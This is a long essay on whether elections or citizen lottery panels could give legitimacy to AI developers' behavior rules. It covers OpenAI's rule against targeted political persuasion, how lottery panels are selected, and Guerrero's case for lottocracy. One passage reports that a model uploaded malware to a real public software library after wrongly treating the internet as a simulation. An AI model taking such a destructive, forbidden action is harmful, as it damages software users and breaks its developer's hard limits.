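# Sortition and election as sources of legitimacy for AI behavior rules

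## Who writes AI behavior rules, and what it means to legitimate them

Behavior rules are the written principles that an AI developer trains and tests its models against. They cover what a model should value, which requests it should refuse and how it should treat contested questions. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September 2026. The companies wrote these texts without a vote by any electorate or parliament, and hundreds of millions of people now interact with the models.

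Election and sortition are two procedures for making public decisions that might give AI behavior rules more legitimacy. In an election, citizens vote for representatives, who make the rules and must later seek re-election to stay in office. In sortition, decision-makers are chosen by lot, as jurors are in many countries. Its usual modern form is the lottery panel, a group of ordinary people, usually balanced by demographic quotas, who hear evidence, deliberate and report. Scholars call such a group a minipublic, and a large one a citizens' assembly. Some philosophers would let these bodies make law in place of elected parliaments, partly because they think voters know too little to stop organized interests from controlling politicians. Whether either procedure suits the rules of a privately owned AI model depends on what those rules are, who writes them now and what anyone would gain by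 legitimating them.

### How a written rule enters a model

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of treating the person who types to it. The developer's rules come in after that. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, a post that accompanied the January 2026 text, explains that existing Claude models generate conversations in which the constitution might matter, replies that fit it and rankings of possible replies, and that Anthropic can train later models on the results. The document therefore works more like a marking scheme than a list of orders that the model reads before each answer. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, also thinks its use in creating and grading training data matters more than its use as an instruction. Similarly, OpenAI's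 *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a plan to give the first version, in 2024, to the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer.

Training of this kind is inexact, so legitimating a behavior rule means legitimating intended behavior, which may differ from what the model does. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training lags behind the latest wording, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson by accident, and can never cover every situation that users bring. OpenAI also aims to write the text up to three months ahead of what its models do, so part of the gap is deliberate. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, focusing on how well each followed its own developer's rules, as judged by a model from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet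 averaged 84 percent and GPT-4.1 averaged 79, with a lower score for GPT-4.1 on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are old now, and in March 2026 OpenAI published its own test suite in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Newer models can still break the rules. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly treated the live internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably in breach of one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do.

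### Who writes the rules now

The current version of *Claude's Constitution* dates from 21 January 2026 and lists five people as authors, together with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, apply it only to the general-access models and expect to revise it. Anthropic asked outsiders for comments before publishing it. The Harvard Gazette counts more than a dozen external reviewers, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a California judge and a Vatican official. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) found fifteen names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

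Anthropic chose these people for their expertise, they commented, and Anthropic made the decisions. Zittrain, one of them, noted at a Harvard panel later in the year that Anthropic has openly said its constitution is not one in the law-school sense of "constitutive and flowing from the governed".

Many people contribute to the Model Spec, nearly all of them OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI, any employee may comment or propose a change, dozens have written text, and a group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approves the final version. Outside comments reach the drafters through feedback forms, published criticism and organized consultations. One consultation surveyed more than a thousand people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published afterward, opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone,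 but OpenAI still defines it for its own models.

OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 did not change that arrangement. It regrouped the text around five values, which CNA lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company writes the document and sets the limits, developers steer their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

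OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so the October 2026 revision is at least the fifth in under fourteen months. If a parliament or panel approved one version, its approval would soon be attached to a different one.

### The persuasion rule

One rule in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars a model from writing political messages tailored to a particular person. The model must not produce advice or content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, though it may write political material for a broad audience.

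The line between general and targeted political persuasion is clearer in the text's examples than in its wording. The model will write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice. It refuses to write a letter that plays on the insecurities of a user's neighbor John to turn him against the mayor, but offers to write one without the personal targeting. It also declines to write posts that use young British adults' money worries to stir up anti-government feeling among them. The hardest example concerns a 41-year-old father of two who asks the model to change his own mind about his vote. The model gives him information on the issues he cares about and general arguments for the other side, but no pitch tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate.

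OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, the highest of five levels of authority, above system, developer, user and guideline. Users can override a guideline implicitly (asking for a realistic pirate lifts the one against swearing), but neither users nor developers can override a root rule. The wording quoted here is from October 2025. A year later Mowshowitz found OpenAI's "red-line principles" unchanged, including a commitment not to let the models be used for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. The October 2026 text also covers the model's own political even-handedness. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have called themselves committed Democrats should still get both camps' arguments on a Supreme Court ruling unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

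Reasonable people can disagree about the persuasion rule, which is partly why it is a useful example. Canvassers routinely tailor political arguments to the listener, and so do people arguing about an election with their families. A town council candidate who cannot afford a consultant might gain more from a permissive rule than a national party would. On the other side, a canvasser reaches only a few dozen people in an evening, knows little about most of them, and has to talk to them in person. OpenAI's stated reason for the rule is caution while its models' persuasive abilities grow. A blanket ban on persuasion would not settle the matter either. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, points out that people sometimes should change their minds.

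The other reason for choosing this rule is that elected politicians have a direct stake in it. CHAI cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which AI moved voters by up to two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's margin in that year's popular vote. The models were weaker than today's, and an effect measured in an experiment may not carry over to an election. But politicians can doubt the number and still care who gets to use the tool. A party with detailed data on every voter gains from a permissive rule, while a party without it may prefer a ban. Legislators who vote on the persuasion rule are therefore voting on the terms of their own next campaign. They have no such stake in a rule against helping someone make a nerve agent, where they want the same thing as everyone else.

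OpenAI also has its own interests in these rules. One of its stated goals for the Model Spec is to maintain its license to operate, which it describes as protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Elected officials are better placed than other officials to threaten that license.

### Legitimacy, and three things it is not

Legitimacy is the standing of a decision-maker or procedure that gives people who disagree with a result a reason to accept it. For example, a campaign volunteer might ask a model for a letter to one undecided voter, and the model might refuse because of a rule she thinks is foolish. If the arguments for the rule have already failed to convince her, she needs some other reason to accept it. If an election produced the rule, she could be told that she voted in it and can vote again. With sortition, she could be told that people like her, chosen by lot, heard both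 sides and settled on the rule. Today, a company can tell her that it makes the model.

Whether a rule is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. The ban on tailored messages may be right and still come from a body with no standing to impose it, just as a properly elected parliament can pass a bad law. The distinction would hardly matter if everyone could check the right answer for themselves, as they can with a sum, but most behavior rules can't be checked that way. OpenAI concedes that models often work in areas where there is no one morally correct answer on which everyone can agree, and that greater intelligence in the model will not determine which trade-offs to make. Some theorists do connect correctness to legitimacy, holding that a procedure earns part of its standing by tending to reach good decisions. Even for them, the standing belongs to the procedure and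 survives the occasional mistake.

Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. Suppose a country's law would let a developer ban tailored political messages, allow them, or allow them with a label. The law would then permit whichever choice the company made without giving the volunteer a reason to accept it. The Model Spec itself depends on a difference between what is lawful and what is acceptable. OpenAI has its models operate within local law, but where that law forces them to leave something out, they must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI would have no reason to require this notice if it thought legality settled everything.

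Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a decision as legitimate, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. Because it can be measured, it is easy to mistake for actual legitimacy, but people can trust a sham procedure or distrust a fair one. A survey may also fail to measure perceived legitimacy. When OpenAI polled a thousand people in 2025, it found that they largely agreed with the content of the Model Spec. Someone can agree with every line and still think the company had no right to decide, or dislike a rule and accept it because of how it was made.

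### Does a company's rule need legitimating at all?

Many people would say that AI behavior rules don't need public legitimation. A newspaper sets its editorial line without a referendum, and readers who dislike it buy another paper. On this view, an AI model is a product, its behavior rules are a design decision, and an unhappy customer can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", the attempt to change an organization by complaining to it.

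The companies have supplied much of this argument themselves. Carlsmith says one purpose of publishing a constitution is to help users make an informed choice between AI systems, and he considers a rich ecosystem of different approaches important. Users who stay with one system can also adjust much of its behavior. OpenAI tries to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, which users can override most easily. It also gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose out in an open market. Anyone who finds this too confining can download and change an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. OpenAI released two in August 2025.

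A more principled version of the argument deserves more weight than the market one. Political philosophers have mostly asked for legitimacy where power is coercive. A state can fine or imprison people who break its rules, but when a company's model declines to write a letter, the customer is as free to write it as she was before the model existed. If the refusal resembles an editor's judgment, the worry is a public body with the power to direct it. A legislature that dictates how machines may talk about politics could be much more dangerous than a cautious company.

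Scale is one problem for the market version. The Model Spec describes a system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users, and most people never change a default setting. The document also predicts that AI will become a foundational technology "analogous to basic internet infrastructure". People do not usually treat infrastructure as a matter of consumer choice, so the company cannot easily compare its models to both infrastructure and a consumer product. Users also have few alternatives. *SpecEval*, which included models from the United States and China, covered six developers. If the leading developers adopt much the same rule on a question, switching between them changes little, and switching is harder for a user whose assistant has built up months of memory about her work.

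The persuasion rule exposes a deeper weakness. Personalization does not help, because the rule sits at the root level, where no setting can change it. Exit does not help John, the neighbor, who has the most at stake. He did not choose the model that wrote the letter, may not know that a model wrote it, and cannot protect himself by canceling a subscription. Open-weight models make his position worse, because a campaign that wants to exploit his insecurities can use one to escape the rule and still send him the letter. This also answers much of the point about coercion. Nobody forces John to do anything, but someone else's decision about a rule changes what strangers can easily do to him and to an election in which he votes.

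Users' ability to leave therefore provides most of the legitimacy needed for defaults on tone, length, format and many other matters that affect only the user. It provides very little for rules that affect other people, though that doesn't settle how to address those effects. A state could regulate the use of tailored messages through campaign law without changing the model's rules, and people who fear government control of machine speech will prefer that route. But politicians also write campaign law, so they would still have a stake in the question.

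### How organizers draw a lottery panel

In practice, selection by lot is only partly random. Organizers invite a large number of people at random, then make a second random draw from those who volunteer, subject to quotas. The phrase "chosen by lot" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a single draw that includes everyone.

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019 to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions. The organizers sent letters to 30,000 households, taking most of the addresses at random from the whole country and the rest from poorer areas, where fewer people tend to reply. In response, 1,748 people said they were willing and available, a little under 6 for every 100 letters. A computer then drew 110 members from this pool so that the group matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural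 home and level of concern about climate change.

If the second draw had been a plain lottery, each volunteer would have had the same chance of selection, 110 in 1,748, or about 6.3 percent. But the volunteers were not representative of the country, as is usual for such panels. The quotas correct for this by making the chances unequal. For any one quota, if a group makes up a share *s* of the population and supplies *n* of the volunteers, and the panel has *k* seats, then each volunteer in the group has on average a chance of *k* × *s* / *n*.

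As an example with invented education figures, if graduates were 30 percent of adults but 60 percent of the 1,748 volunteers, about 1,049 graduates would compete for 33 of the 110 seats, a chance of 3.1 percent each. The other 699 or so volunteers would compete for 77 seats, a chance of 11 percent each. A non-graduate volunteer would then be three and a half times as likely to get a seat as a graduate.

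The inequality among volunteers is less serious than it sounds, because it makes up for an earlier inequality in who volunteered. Graduates and non-graduates end up with seats in proportion to their numbers in the whole population. But quotas cannot correct for differences within each group between people who answer such letters and people who throw them away. The non-graduates who reply may differ from those who don't in free time, confidence, trust in officials or taste for argument. This is a real worry for a panel on the persuasion rule. Organizers could set a quota for past vote, as the climate assembly did for concern about the climate, and still end up with Conservatives, Labour voters and abstainers who all enjoy talking politics with strangers. That shared trait is not neutral when the panel is deciding how far such conversations may go.

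When a panel must meet seven quotas at once, a volunteer with an unusual combination of traits may be nearly indispensable to its balance, while another may fit almost no panel that meets them. Older software picked people one at a time, filling the most pressing quota first, which could unintentionally leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Nature, 2021), Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta and colleagues treated selection as a problem of fair division. Their method draws a panel by lottery from those that satisfy the quotas, setting the odds so that volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas permit. One version, Leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. On data from ten assemblies, it gave substantially fairer chances than the earlier method, and organizers had by then used it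 to select more than 40 panels.

Volunteers report their own traits, and nobody checks whether a man who claims to be unconcerned about the climate really is. In 2024 Flanigan, Liang, Procaccia and Wang showed, in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, that Leximin is highly vulnerable to false reports because it gives very large chances of selection to people who claim a scarce combination of traits. The opposite approach, which limits the highest chance, resists manipulation but can be very unfair to the volunteers with the lowest chances. In the same year, Baharav and Flanigan proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which limits both extremes. This matters for the persuasion rule because a campaign organization that wanted its people on the panel would have every reason to learn which answers on the form are scarce.

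These algorithms choose only among people already in the pool. The strongest argument supporters of sortition can offer a disappointed volunteer is that she might have been on the panel. For most people, that is true only in the sense that they might have received an invitation and answered it. For a model with users on every continent, it may not be true even in that sense, because organizers have no worldwide list of addresses to draw from.

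### Panels, surveys and open calls

Three ways of asking the public get mixed up in discussions of AI, and the differences decide what the results can justify.

A survey sample also starts from random or balanced selection, but its members answer alone, usually within minutes and without hearing evidence. The aim is to estimate what the population thinks now, which larger samples do more precisely. With a random sample of 1,000 and an evenly split public, the estimate will usually land within about three percentage points of the truth; with 110 people, the margin is about nine. A lottery panel is therefore a poor opinion poll, even before allowing for who volunteers, and a 60 to 50 vote in an assembly of 110 is very weak evidence of which side has a majority in the country. A minority of 1 percent has about a one in three chance of having no member in a purely random group of that size. Quotas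 can prevent this for some groups, but organizers can set only so many.

A panel's members have time to hear witnesses, question them, and listen to and argue with one another, and they may change their minds. Their report is therefore evidence of what a cross-section of people might conclude if they looked into the matter. Because the rest of the public has not gone through that process, the report may differ from what the public thinks. Democratic theorists seriously disagree about whether the public then has any reason to go along with the report's conclusions.

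The organizer of an open call for comments doesn't choose who takes part. Anyone may answer, and the people who do are those who heard about it and cared enough to reply. An open call about the persuasion rule will draw replies from campaign consultants, civil liberties groups, academics and people with a grievance about a refused letter. Counting those replies would be a mistake, but they are worth reading because one good comment can reveal a case that the drafters missed, such as a disability charity that wants to write to each legislator about that legislator's own voting record. An open call also lets anyone with something to say contribute, whereas a lottery panel turns away nearly everyone who would like to be heard.

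OpenAI's feedback forms are an open call, and its 2025 exercise with a thousand people was a survey. Anthropic chose fifteen experts to review its text, rather than drawing reviewers by lottery.

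## The argument that elections fail through voter ignorance and capture

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks that countries should choose their lawmakers by lot instead of electing them. He argued for this in a 2014 article, "Against Elections", and expanded the argument in his 2024 book, *Lottocracy: Democracy Without Elections*. The article's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, presents lotteries as a legitimate alternative that would do better than electoral democracy. Guerrero writes about governments, so his argument has to work for ordinary laws before anyone can apply it to AI behavior rules.

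Guerrero treats political institutions as tools. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he lists some of the jobs they should do, such as keeping people safe, protecting rights and promoting welfare, and judges institutions by how well they do them. In a discussion of his book with readers of the sortition blog Equality by Lot (*Alexander Guerrero's new book*, 2024), he calls the book's version of this standard "sensibility", meaning how accurately a political system tracks the facts and how well it acts on them. He also assumes that there are objective moral facts, so a policy can be wrong even if everyone likes it.

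### The argument in six steps

The core of the argument runs as follows.

1. Modern policy is too complex to understand without serious study.
2. Voters are rationally ignorant of it, because studying it costs each of them more than she could gain.
3. Voters who know so little cannot hold elected officials to account.
4. Powerful interests capture officials whom nobody holds to account.
5. Captured officials make bad policy.
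6. Bodies chosen by lot avoid the problem, because their members study the issue and never have to win an election.

These steps cover only one side of a dilemma. Elected officials might instead follow public opinion closely, and then laws would directly reflect voters' ignorance. Guerrero thinks it more plausible that ignorance shields officials from scrutiny, so he focuses mostly on the steps about accountability and capture.

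### Ignorance and accountability

The complexity of policy is hard to dispute, but whether ignorance is rational depends on what the voter wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter would gain $5,000 if the better of two candidates won and has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. Finding out which candidate is better would then be worth a twentieth of a cent to her. If she also cares about fifty million other people who would each gain as much, it would be worth $25,000. Ignorance is therefore rational only for a fairly selfish voter. This does little to weaken the argument, which depends only on voters being ignorant, whatever the reason, and the evidence that they are is strong. Guerrero cites the political scientist John Ferejohn, who concluded from decades of research that most people know little about their elected officials, less about the officials' opponents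 and almost nothing about the issues those officials deal with.

Guerrero distinguishes several kinds of ignorance, any of which can stop a voter from judging her representative. For example, when a bill to replace lead water pipes comes up, a voter may not know how her representative voted on it (conduct ignorance) or what lead pipes do to people (issue ignorance). Even if she knows both, she may not be able to tell whether the bill was good for the country (broad evaluative ignorance) or for her (narrow evaluative ignorance). She can still vote him out, but Guerrero uses "meaningful accountability" only for cases in which voters act on informed monitoring of an official's conduct.

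The standard reply is that voters can use shortcuts instead of learning these things. They can vote for a party whose general outlook they share, follow an organization they trust, or ask whether life has improved since the last election. Guerrero doubts all three. Party labels may be too coarse to help on a particular issue. Sorting credible endorsements from bought ones can take as much work as studying the issue itself, and on obscure questions there may be nobody trustworthy to follow. Asking whether life has improved fails when voters misjudge the causes, and he cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels showing that voters punish incumbents for events that had nothing to do with them.

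These replies work better for pipe regulations than for war or abortion. Guerrero's book describes how a change of majority can reverse a legislature's position on military spending, abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The reviewer in Boston Review uses this passage against him, drawing on Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, political theorists who have written a book against lottocracy. If policy swings so predictably with the party in power, a voter who knows little beyond the party labels can still push policy in the direction she wants. The reviewer adds that party-list systems, which allocate seats in proportion to each party's vote, would give voters more parties to choose from and put less weight on candidates' personalities. Guerrero considers these systems and still expects them to do worse than a lottery.

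Voters therefore seem to have real control over the direction of policy on prominent issues, but very little over the details or over matters that never reach the news. Guerrero partly agrees, arguing that a few hot-button issues draw attention away from the rest, which are then decided out of public view. But the control voters do have over prominent issues weakens the claim that accountability has broken down altogether.

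### From weak accountability to capture

Guerrero defines a captured official as one who uses his position to advance the interests of the powerful when they conflict with good or responsive policy. Some captured officials do this knowingly. Others come to believe sincerely in the policies their backers prefer, because those backers influence which experts they hear and which problems they think are urgent. Guerrero suggests that sincere capture may be more pernicious because it is harder to detect.

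His evidence is mostly American. He cites Martin Gilens, who found that when the richest Americans and everyone else want different things, policy mostly follows the rich. That result fits capture, but it also fits other explanations, such as legislators favoring wealthy people's views because they are wealthy themselves. According to Boston Review, the median member of Congress is over twelve times as wealthy as the median American household.

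This was the main complaint of a reviewer who debated Guerrero in Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*. He pointed out that nobody would say a manufacturer sold shoddy goods because its shareholders had captured it. Likewise, if elected officials belong to an elite with its own interests, they will serve those interests even if nobody corrupts them. Guerrero replied that the book treats ignorance and what he calls distortion as separate problems. Distortion covers any motive that turns officials away from the community's problems, including their own values and backgrounds. The reply is fair, and it makes the book's case depend less on voter ignorance than the six steps suggest.

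If weak accountability were enough to produce capture, a lottery legislature would be captured too, because nobody can vote out its members. Guerrero must therefore be making the narrower claim that officials are vulnerable to capture when they need money, allies and favorable coverage to win and keep their seats and voters also can't monitor them. That claim is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on how well other safeguards would protect a lottery body.

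Guerrero says that capture leads to "generally—although not uniformly" bad policy. Captured officials have reason to ignore inconvenient evidence and to use expert hearings to justify decisions they have already made. The argument is convincing where people agree on the goal, as they do about lead in drinking water. On abortion or taxes, people disagree about which policies are bad, and someone who rejects Guerrero's view that there are objective moral facts will want to know who decides.

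### The legislature Guerrero proposes

The book's version would replace the United States Congress with twenty legislatures, each responsible for one area such as health care, trade or water. Guerrero calls them SILLs, for single-issue lottery-selected legislatures. Each would have 450 members, chosen by lottery from all adult citizens for three-year terms. A third would leave each year, so 300 would always have at least a year's experience.

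Service would be voluntary, because Guerrero thinks a government can force people to attend but can't easily force them to try. Members would earn perhaps $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they earned more than that. They would also get relocation expenses and legal protection for their jobs.

Guerrero describes the work in stages:

- **Agenda.** Advocacy groups and citizens' groups put forward proposals, and members in their second or third year choose a few for close study.
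- **Learning.** Members hear from experts, advocates and people the policy would affect. Organizers might draw experts at random from a database of qualified people, while advocates would earn a hearing through signatures and endorsements.
- **Consultation and deliberation.** Members discuss the proposals with the public, in town-hall meetings for example, and argue them out among themselves. Some take the opposing side deliberately to prevent groupthink.
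- **Drafting and voting.** Members write the law with professional help, publish drafts for comment and vote.

The result would be binding law. Other lottery-selected bodies, called Structural Assemblies, would set procedures, settle disputes over which legislature handles what, and divide the budget. Guerrero also does not want an elected president because, he said in an interview published by the University of Virginia's law school (UVA Law, 2023), presidential elections dominate and distort the political agenda.

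Several safeguards would protect members from capture. In the 2021 version, members would receive their salary only if they avoided prohibited contact with interested parties, took no money or favors from them before or after serving, and agreed to continued monitoring. Experts would have to disclose their funding and employers.

### What changed between the article and the book

The bodies became fewer and larger. The 2014 design, as quoted in The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014), already had three-year terms and replaced a third of the members each year, but each body had 300 people. By 2021 Guerrero was imagining thirty such bodies. The book's twenty bodies of 450 have the same total membership, 9,000, with 3,000 newcomers a year. The more important change was the cut in pay, which he had put at around $500,000 a year in 2021. Lower pay would keep members closer to the people they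 are supposed to resemble, although one commenter on Equality by Lot objected that even three years at $100,000 would move them into a different social world. Lower pay would also weaken the rules against improper contact, since members who broke them would have less to lose.

In the 2014 abstract, Guerrero named two significant failings of elected government. By the 2023 interview, his diagnosis had broadened to four problems with elections: voters can't hold officials to account, parties divide people into hostile camps, politicians discount anything beyond the next election, and elected officials are unrepresentative. Only the first depends directly on voter ignorance.

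Guerrero also spends much more of the book defending a system with no elections. He told Equality by Lot that keeping elections as a significant part of any system would preserve many of their faults, so he has doubts about both one-off citizens' assemblies and legislatures with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot. He added long chapters on equality, participation, accountability and legitimacy, and one on how a country might make the change. He proposes starting with towns and counties, and in the interview he called Congress "an absurd place to start".

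### Would the safeguards work as well on elected members?

An industry can capture legislators by promising them lucrative jobs after they leave office. Guerrero's safeguards are meant to prevent this for members chosen by lottery, but the Boston Review critic points out that they could do the same for elected members. Congress could pay its members more, restrict their contact with lobbyists, and ban them from taking industry jobs afterward. If these measures work, much of the advantage Guerrero claims for a lottery comes from the safeguards rather than from random selection.

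The rules might even be easier to enforce in Congress. It has 535 members, many of whom stay for decades, while the SILLs would release 3,000 people into the job market every year. After twenty years the monitors would have close to 60,000 former members to watch, most of them of no interest to journalists. But each one would be less useful to a lobbyist. A company that wanted a majority in one SILL would need 226 members, a third of whom would be gone within a year on average. Guerrero makes this point himself, contrasting rotating members with long-serving committee members, who can be useful allies for decades.

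His best reply is that elections themselves create some kinds of capture. Donors and parties influence who can run for office, and those who win need more money to run again. Banning gifts or later jobs doesn't remove that dependence. Public funding of campaigns would reduce it, and random selection removes it completely. Guerrero worked with election reformers at law school and came away thinking that most of their routes to reform were treacherous. He may be right, but a fair comparison would be between a lottery with strong safeguards and an electoral system with equally strong ones.

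The Boston Review critic also describes two routes of capture that a lottery would leave open, public opinion and expert advice. If media owners can shape what voters believe, they can shape what future members believe before the lottery picks them. Guerrero relies on the learning stage to correct this, which makes the choice of experts crucial. He argues that if organizers drew experts at random from a large accredited pool, an industry would have to buy an entire academic field. But an industry may be able to influence a field just by funding some research questions and neglecting others, and disclosure rules would not reveal which studies were never done.

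The other route to capture is the agenda. Few citizens would know that a water legislature existed, let alone have time to write proposals for it. An industry facing stricter rules would have the time, and could swamp the members with proposals designed to distract them. Guerrero would also guide members with a poll of citizens who had followed several days of discussion of the final proposals. The critic expects powerful interests to organize that audience too. People who wanted to resist across all twenty bodies would need a permanent organization with shared priorities and volunteers in every field. The critic says this would more or less be a political party, and Guerrero expects parties to matter far less without elections.

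### Would inexperienced members depend on staff and experts?

In the UVA Law interview, the host, Mike Livermore, suggested that officials in permanent agencies would learn to manage a legislature whose members kept changing. Guerrero agreed that experienced officials might manipulate their statistics and that ordinary members might not be able to tell. But he said that elected legislators have the same difficulty and that many of them are captured as well. He also thinks members chosen by lottery would choose agency heads on merit, through open applications.

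That comparison leaves out the party experts Livermore mentioned earlier. Each American party has a group of people who follow a policy area for years and know the agencies, the companies and the interest groups. They are partisan and may be captured, but they can tell when an official is bluffing. Guerrero hopes for nonpartisan civil servants in their place. That would improve the civil service, but it wouldn't give the members a source of advice outside it.

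The Boston Review critic accepts that anyone can become competent with enough time and training, but doubts that three years is enough to learn to evaluate expert testimony on something as complicated as hydrology. He cites a finding that 54 percent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level. The staggered terms would help, since experienced members would outnumber newcomers two to one, but members would still leave just as they became good at the job.

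Guerrero rejects the objection that if members must rely on experts this much, the experts might as well decide. He does so partly on grounds of political equality and partly because useful knowledge is scattered widely. A tenant or a nurse may notice a problem that no specialist has studied. That is a good reason to include ordinary people, though they must still decide what to do when the specialists disagree. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, asks whether members should defer to experts, and what they should do if they think the experts are mistaken. She also complains that Guerrero doesn't explain how organizers would pick the experts, but his 2021 article on single-issue legislatures does so at some length. Accreditation and random draws do not settle her harder question of how much weight members should give the experts.

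### Politics without an opposition

Another criticism concerns what elections do besides select people. Amanda Greene (2026), in a review titled *Lottocracy*, admires the care in Guerrero's book but thinks he leaves political competition out of his account of how governments solve problems. She cites John Stuart Mill, who thought a deliberating body needed an organized opposition to keep it from drifting into mediocrity. The opposition's members would always have a motive to obstruct, which is often a nuisance but sometimes exposes a mistake.

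Guerrero thinks this kind of rivalry is mostly harmful. He thinks parties manufacture conflict over a few divisive issues, and that people could cooperate on many others if they weren't divided by party. He would have members argue the opposing case, which partly substitutes for an opposition. But unlike a party that hopes to win the next election, those members have no reason to keep looking for flaws after the vote.

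Greene also worries about reform movements. Under elections, a movement can found a party or take one over, win a majority and change the law. Under lottocracy, it could protest, petition and try to change public opinion, which Guerrero notes would eventually change the views of the people selected by lottery. Greene thinks a society without a more direct outlet for reform might become unstable, and she is surprised that Guerrero, who is so interested in solving problems, pays so little attention to this one.

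Her other main objection is to Guerrero's method. For a value such as political equality, he lists the possible meanings (ten in this case), eliminates those he considers unattractive or unworkable, and finds that lottocracy does well enough on the rest. Greene compares this to a salesman promising that a jacket will suit every occasion except the ones the buyer wouldn't want to attend. She thinks the method also separates things that are valuable in combination. A protest vote lets someone express anger and may push a party to change its platform, and considering the two effects separately makes voting look less valuable than it is.

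Guerrero presents lottocracy as an idea to try out and revise. When the Equality by Lot reviewer accused him of letting experts design the system for everyone else, he quoted passages from the book to this effect and pointed to the Structural Assemblies, through which citizens chosen by lot could change the rules. This answers the charge of dictating a blueprint but not Greene's objection, which would apply to any version without organized political competition.

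### What the argument offers someone who disagrees

Suppose a water legislature cuts a farmer's allowance by a third, and she thinks this is wrong. Guerrero's argument gives her two main reasons to accept the decision.

The more important one is that lottery bodies make better decisions overall. If they had a long record of producing better water policy than Congress, she would have a good reason to accept a decision she disliked, as a patient might trust a surgeon with excellent results. But no country has ever governed itself this way on a modern scale, so for now she would be relying on a forecast. She might also dispute what counts as better. She could agree that the cut will save the river and still think the legislature gave too little weight to farmers' livelihoods. Guerrero himself expects deep and persistent disagreement about values, and an appeal to good results is weakest there.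 It could do a lot to persuade her where everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to get it.

The other reason is that she had the same chance of serving as anyone else. Nobody on the water legislature bought or inherited a seat, and that should count for something with her. According to Greene, Guerrero puts the lifetime odds of serving in some lottery institution at roughly 12 percent and considers this more meaningful than the tiny chance of swinging an election. Most of that figure depends on his plan for similar bodies in states and towns, because the national legislatures would admit only 180,000 people over a sixty-year adult life, well under one in a thousand American adults. Boston Review's critic adds that people would be equally likely to be invited but not equally able to accept. Someone living on a trust fund can leave home for three years much more easily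 than a farmer can.

The critic imagines a lottery that picks legislators at age eighteen to serve for life. Everyone would have the same chance, yet nearly everyone would live for the rest of their lives under rulers they could not influence. A fair draw can explain why other people got power, but not why a citizen who was not chosen should accept what they do with it.

Guerrero also borrows an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that members chosen by lot are supposed to indicate what people like them would think if they had studied the question. If the farmers in the water legislature voted for the cut after months of hearings, the farmer has some reason to think she would have done the same. If they voted against it and lost, the same reasoning suggests that she would still object after hearing all the evidence. Lever argues more generally that members chosen by lot can claim authority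 only as a group, so a split vote weakens their claim. The farmer could petition the 150 new members who arrive the following year, but she could not vote against the ones who outvoted her side.

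## Whether the ignorance and capture argument holds for AI behavior rules

Guerrero built his argument around ordinary lawmaking, where policies are hard to understand and elected officials vote on them. AI behavior rules differ on both points. The persuasion rule is short, and anyone who has received a campaign letter can form a view of it in ten minutes. It is harder to know how reliably training produces the intended behavior, how much tailoring adds to a message's effect, and whether a campaign could get the same letter from an open-weight model. Guerrero's premise about complexity therefore holds for predicting a rule's effects, but much less for judging whether its aim is good.

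### What voters know about the rules

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 96 percent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. But someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing that its developer writes behavior rules for it. Many people also misunderstand how the tools work. When the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked Americans what happens when they ask a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45 percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers may well assume that a refusal means the data is missing, and never wonder who decided that it should refuse.

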